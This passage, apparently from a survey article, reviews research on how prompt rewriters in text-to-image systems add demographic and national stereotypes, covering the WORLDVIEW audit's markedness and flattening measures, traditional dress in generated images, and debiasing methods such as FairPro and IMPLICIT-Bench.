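Here *N* is the total number of images and $q_i$ is the target share for group *i*. In the example for "doctor", the model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A set of 20 images would therefore have 11 White, 4 Asian, 1 Black and 4 other doctors, while equal shares would give 5 of each. Anyone who sees these shares can object to them, which wasn't possible with the hidden words DALL-E 2 added to prompts.

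When the target is a mix of skin tones, the system can also check its results. It compares each target share with the share that actually appeared, $p_i$:

$$\text{error}=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$$

If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin and the images are 80%, 15% and 5%, the error is about 0.33, where 0 is a perfect match. In tests with 36 prompts, the method moved skin tones in the intended direction.

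Matching the racial statistics for doctors doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones, because racial categories don't correspond neatly to skin tones. A user could also choose a biased target, which Nizam and Davis don't claim to prevent. For a single picture, an editable description like FIBO's would be more useful than a set of percentages.

Most people would probably leave such settings alone, so the company would still have to choose the defaults. When there are no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", Nizam and Davis's system gives equal shares to six skin types. That is also a choice, since those types aren't equally common in the world or in any one country, but users can see and replace it.

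## How rewriting adds national and cultural stereotypes

When a user names a country, a rewriter often adds scenery, clothing or food that people associate with it. For example, Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt, and the expanded prompt described someone running along the Nile in Cairo with the pyramids in the background. That scene is reasonable for a run in Cairo, but it becomes part of a stereotype if the rewriter also puts pyramids behind Egyptian offices and birthday parties.

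OpenAI added genders and ethnicities to prompts on purpose, but the language model probably adds pyramids because "Egypt" and "pyramid" often appear together in its training text.

Earlier audits of cultural bias examined only finished images, so they couldn't show whether the rewriter or the generator had added stereotyped details such as pyramids. Urman and colleagues examined the rewriter and the generator separately.

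### The WORLDVIEW test set

The researchers wrote 280 short prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 on each of 14 subjects, including housing, politics, religion, advertising and policing. People from 12 national backgrounds worked on the prompts to avoid descriptions that assume a Western setting.

Each of the 280 prompts has one English version that names no place and 31 versions that each name a place and are written in a language spoken there. The Italian version, for example, asks for a living room in Italy. Some places appear in several languages, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers call the full set of 8,960 prompts WORLDVIEW.

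The researchers sent all the requests to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the expanded prompts. Imagen 4 returned one every time. DALL-E 3 failed to return one 152 times, mostly for requests about politics, where it refused 72% of those about China and under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how DALL-E 3 rewrites requests about Chinese politics.

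### How much a place changes the rewrite

The first measure, markedness, compares the expanded prompt for a request that names a place with the expanded prompt for the same request without one:

$$\mathrm{CMS}(p,m,c)=1-\cos\bigl(e(p,m,\varnothing),\,e(p,m,c)\bigr)$$

Here *e* is the embedding of the text that system *m* returned for prompt *p*, either with place *c* or with no place (∅). Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the text for a living room with no place has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the text for an Italian living room has (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.96 and the Italian text's markedness is 0.04. If the text for a Finnish living room has the embedding (0, 1), its cosine with the no-place text is 0.6 and its markedness is 0.4.

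The United States had the lowest average markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a user names no country, the rewritten prompt tends to resemble the one for the United States.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas. For most places, the measure also changes both location and language, because the baseline is in English and most of the other prompts aren't. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany, with prompts in German, scored lower than Australia and India did with prompts in English.

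### The same words whatever the topic

The second measure, flattening, is closer to what people mean by a stereotype. Urman and colleagues listed the words each rewriter had added, removed place names, and looked for words that were common for one place and rare for the others. "Snow" is distinctive of Finland in this sense. They then calculated two shares and averaged them:

$$\mathrm{Prevalence}=\frac{\text{distinctive words added}}{\text{all different words added}}$$

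$$\mathrm{Spread}=\frac{\text{prompts that gained a top-ten word}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

$$\mathrm{CFS}=\frac{\mathrm{Prevalence}+\mathrm{Spread}}{2}$$

Suppose a rewriter adds 1,000 different words to the prompts about one country, and 200 of them are distinctive. Prevalence is then 0.20. If 252 of the 280 prompts gain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words, spread is 0.90 and the flattening score is 0.55.

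Finland scored 0.55 with GPT-Image and Swedish prompts. Switzerland scored above 0.48 with all three systems in all three languages. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts, including those about advertising and politics. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

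These are some of the most distinctive words:

| Place (language of prompt) | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, pine | nordic, snowy, pine, birch | pine, snow, birch, lake |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, fondue, chocolate | alps, mountain, snow, chalet | alps, chalet, edelweiss, dirndl |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus | pyramid, palm, mosque, pharaonic | pyramid, koshary, palm, desert |
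| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, tacos | talavera, mural, tacos, cactus | mariachi, tacos, sombrero, agave |
| United Kingdom (English) | telephone, pub, tea, overcast | bunting, tea, quaint, rainy | victorian, telephone, cab, georgian |
| United States (English) | suburban, picket, eagle, baseball | suburban, porch, autumn, candid | cab, brownstone, skyscraper, frisbee |

The American list also contains clichés, but the rewriters used them in fewer prompts. Some of the other additions are wrong. The dirndl, for instance, is better known as Bavarian and Austrian dress than as Swiss.

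The exact ranking depends on the questionable choice to combine prevalence and spread with an ordinary average. Urman and colleagues argue that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but an ordinary average can be high when only one of them is. A geometric mean would reduce the score in the worked example from 0.55 to 0.42. Spread alone is easier to interpret, and it supports the finding about Switzerland and Finland without any averaging.

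The researchers themselves judged which words were stereotypes by reading the top 20 for each place. Few people would dispute that "sombrero" and "sphinx" are stereotypes, but "birch" is harder to classify because Finland does have many birch trees. The problem is that the rewriter adds birches to scenes that don't need them.

### Testing whether the rewriter causes the stereotypes

Even when an expanded prompt contains stereotypes, the generator might have drawn the same stereotyped picture from the user's own words. To check for this, Urman and colleagues took English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and gave both the originals and GPT-Image's expanded versions to two generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. A vision-language model then described every image, and the researchers counted the words in the descriptions.

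| Place | Word in the description | Generator | Images from original prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | Flux 2 | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | Flux 2 | 0% | 8.8% |
| United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia | desert | Flux 2 | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta | Flux 2 | 7.8% | 16.7% |
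| United States | suburban | Flux 2 | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Each comparison used the same generator, so the expanded prompt must have caused the difference. These comparisons are the best evidence in the study because they show which objects the rewriter added to the pictures.

Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux 2, an increase of about 16% in both. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Some individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread here without dividing by two. The increase also varied widely by country. The United Kingdom's score rose by 34% in SDXL and 52% in Flux 2, while the scores for India and the United States rose by less than 7% in both.

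India is a partial exception because the generators already produced cultural markers from the original prompts, including bindis, dhotis and curry. The rewriter added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli, which are decorative patterns on the ground. Unpaved ground appeared in 6.7% of SDXL's images from the original prompts but in none from the expanded ones. Some Indian users might prefer the stereotype of a festive India to that of a dusty one.

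The test covers only four English-speaking settings, which leaves out the places whose prompts are flattened most. Urman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Switzerland, which separated the effects of language and rewriting. Rewriting an English prompt about Switzerland added lederhosen and fondue to the images. Changing only the language added words with no clear cultural meaning, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests that the main result isn't limited to English-speaking countries, though the test adds only one country.

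Two other limits matter:

- The vision-language model may overlook or exaggerate cultural details. The researchers checked 150 descriptions informally and found no invented ones.
- All the expanded prompts in the test came from one small rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano.

The rewriter is also only one source of the stereotypes. The researchers compared the 20 most distinctive words in the expanded prompts with the 20 most distinctive words in descriptions of images made by the commercial systems. On average, the prompt list included only 33% of the image words for GPT-Image, 44% for DALL-E 3 and 46% for Imagen. Limiting each list to 20 words will miss some matches, but the image generators probably introduced many of the unmatched words.

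### Traditional dress in everyday scenes

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Image for pictures of people from 206 countries doing five ordinary activities. Someone wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the 2,060 images. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia.

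For DALL-E 3, he could also read the expanded prompts. A request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home came back as a Middle Eastern couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", making a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. The word "traditional" was very common in some activities and rare in others:

| Activity | DALL-E 3 prompts that gained "traditional" | Images with traditional dress, both systems |
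|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 88.5% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| Working on a laptop | 1.0% | 12.1% |

Across all five activities, "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the expanded prompts that produced images with traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others. The rewriter may well have contributed to the traditional dress, but this correlation doesn't prove it. The rewriter added the word most often to cooking prompts, which also led to traditional dress most often, so the activity itself could explain part of the correlation. In a cooking scene, "traditional" may also describe the food.

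The soccer results suggest that the generator itself adds traditional dress. Almost a quarter of the soccer images included it, on players or spectators, although rewriting had added the word to hardly any of the prompts. In some images from the two sports activities, people wore clothes that were impractical for running.

Alsudais also found that CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini all gave images with traditional dress higher average scores for matching the prompt, although no prompt had requested it. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 80.0 with traditional dress and 74.4 without. Training a rewriter to raise such scores, as developers did for several systems described earlier, could teach it to add traditional dress.

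### Bias from instructions that produce no visible rewrite

In some newer generators, a language model interprets the prompt according to a system prompt and passes its internal representation straight to the image model. It never writes an expanded prompt that an auditor could read. To examine these system prompts, Park and colleagues had the language model put its interpretation into words. For prompts that named only an occupation, the gender, age or ethnicity in the resulting text matched the image 64% of the time.

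The system prompt seems to explain only a little of the bias. Removing it lowered Qwen-Image's bias score from 0.902 to 0.890 and that of SANA 1.5, a smaller generator, from 0.876 to 0.867, on a scale from 0 (an even mix of people) to 1 (the most uneven mix possible). An even mix is a debatable target, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Attempts at repair

Telling the rewriter to avoid stereotypes does not always reduce them. When Park and colleagues gave the language model a fixed set of fairness instructions, the bias score for occupation prompts rose slightly, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA 1.5. Their method, FairPro, which writes new instructions for each prompt, lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746.

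Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, provide a likely reason why general instructions do so little. They collected 1,831 prompts that tend to produce stereotyped images, such as "a mover helping with relocation", for which Qwen-Image draws a man. A language model rewrote each prompt to make the image less stereotypical, with different amounts of help. The combined score gives an image credit for avoiding the stereotype, but only if it still shows the requested scene:

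| What the rewriter received | Stereotyping (0–5) | Images that fit the prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| A general instruction | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| The closest stereotype in a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| The correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |

When the rewriter wasn't told which stereotype to avoid, it described a "professional mover" in work clothes but did not address gender. When it was given the correct stereotype, it added "regardless of gender". The database search found the correct stereotype for only 40% of prompts, and a real system would encounter many stereotypes that no database lists.

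Even the best result is uncertain, because the same model wrote the prompts and scored the images. When Dai and colleagues used a different judge on a sample, rewriting no longer improved the combined score significantly. Their prompts are also mostly about occupations, race and gender, and few are about nationality.

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested nationality stereotypes in three commercial image generators, using 34 prompts such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". GPT-4o checked the images against 12 questions about negative stereotypes, including those of clothing, food and lifestyle. After GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, the share of questions answered yes fell from 36% to 14%.

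But the new pictures were much less specific. The Bangladeshi person was now shown as confident and smartly dressed in a modern city, and people of other nationalities were also now shown in offices and at social gatherings. This portrayal could become a new stereotype, and the flattening score would not detect it, because a word that the rewriter adds for every country isn't distinctive of any one country. Some of the 17 people Barve and colleagues interviewed preferred the stereotyped images because those images were closer to what they expected.

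Adding cultural detail can also correct mistakes. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people who knew each culture judged whether images showed what the prompt stated and what someone from that culture would expect. When a rewriter added the missing details to 200 low-scoring prompts from ten countries, an automatic score rose from 7.3 to 8.4. A rewriter that avoided all national detail would lose this benefit.

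People also disagree about which details are harmful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss annotators noticed stereotypes in images of their country but saw them as an idealized view that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators thought the stereotypes of their country could harm tourism. The Alpine chalets that WORLDVIEW ranks among the worst cases of flattening may therefore bother Swiss users less than milder cases would bother people elsewhere.
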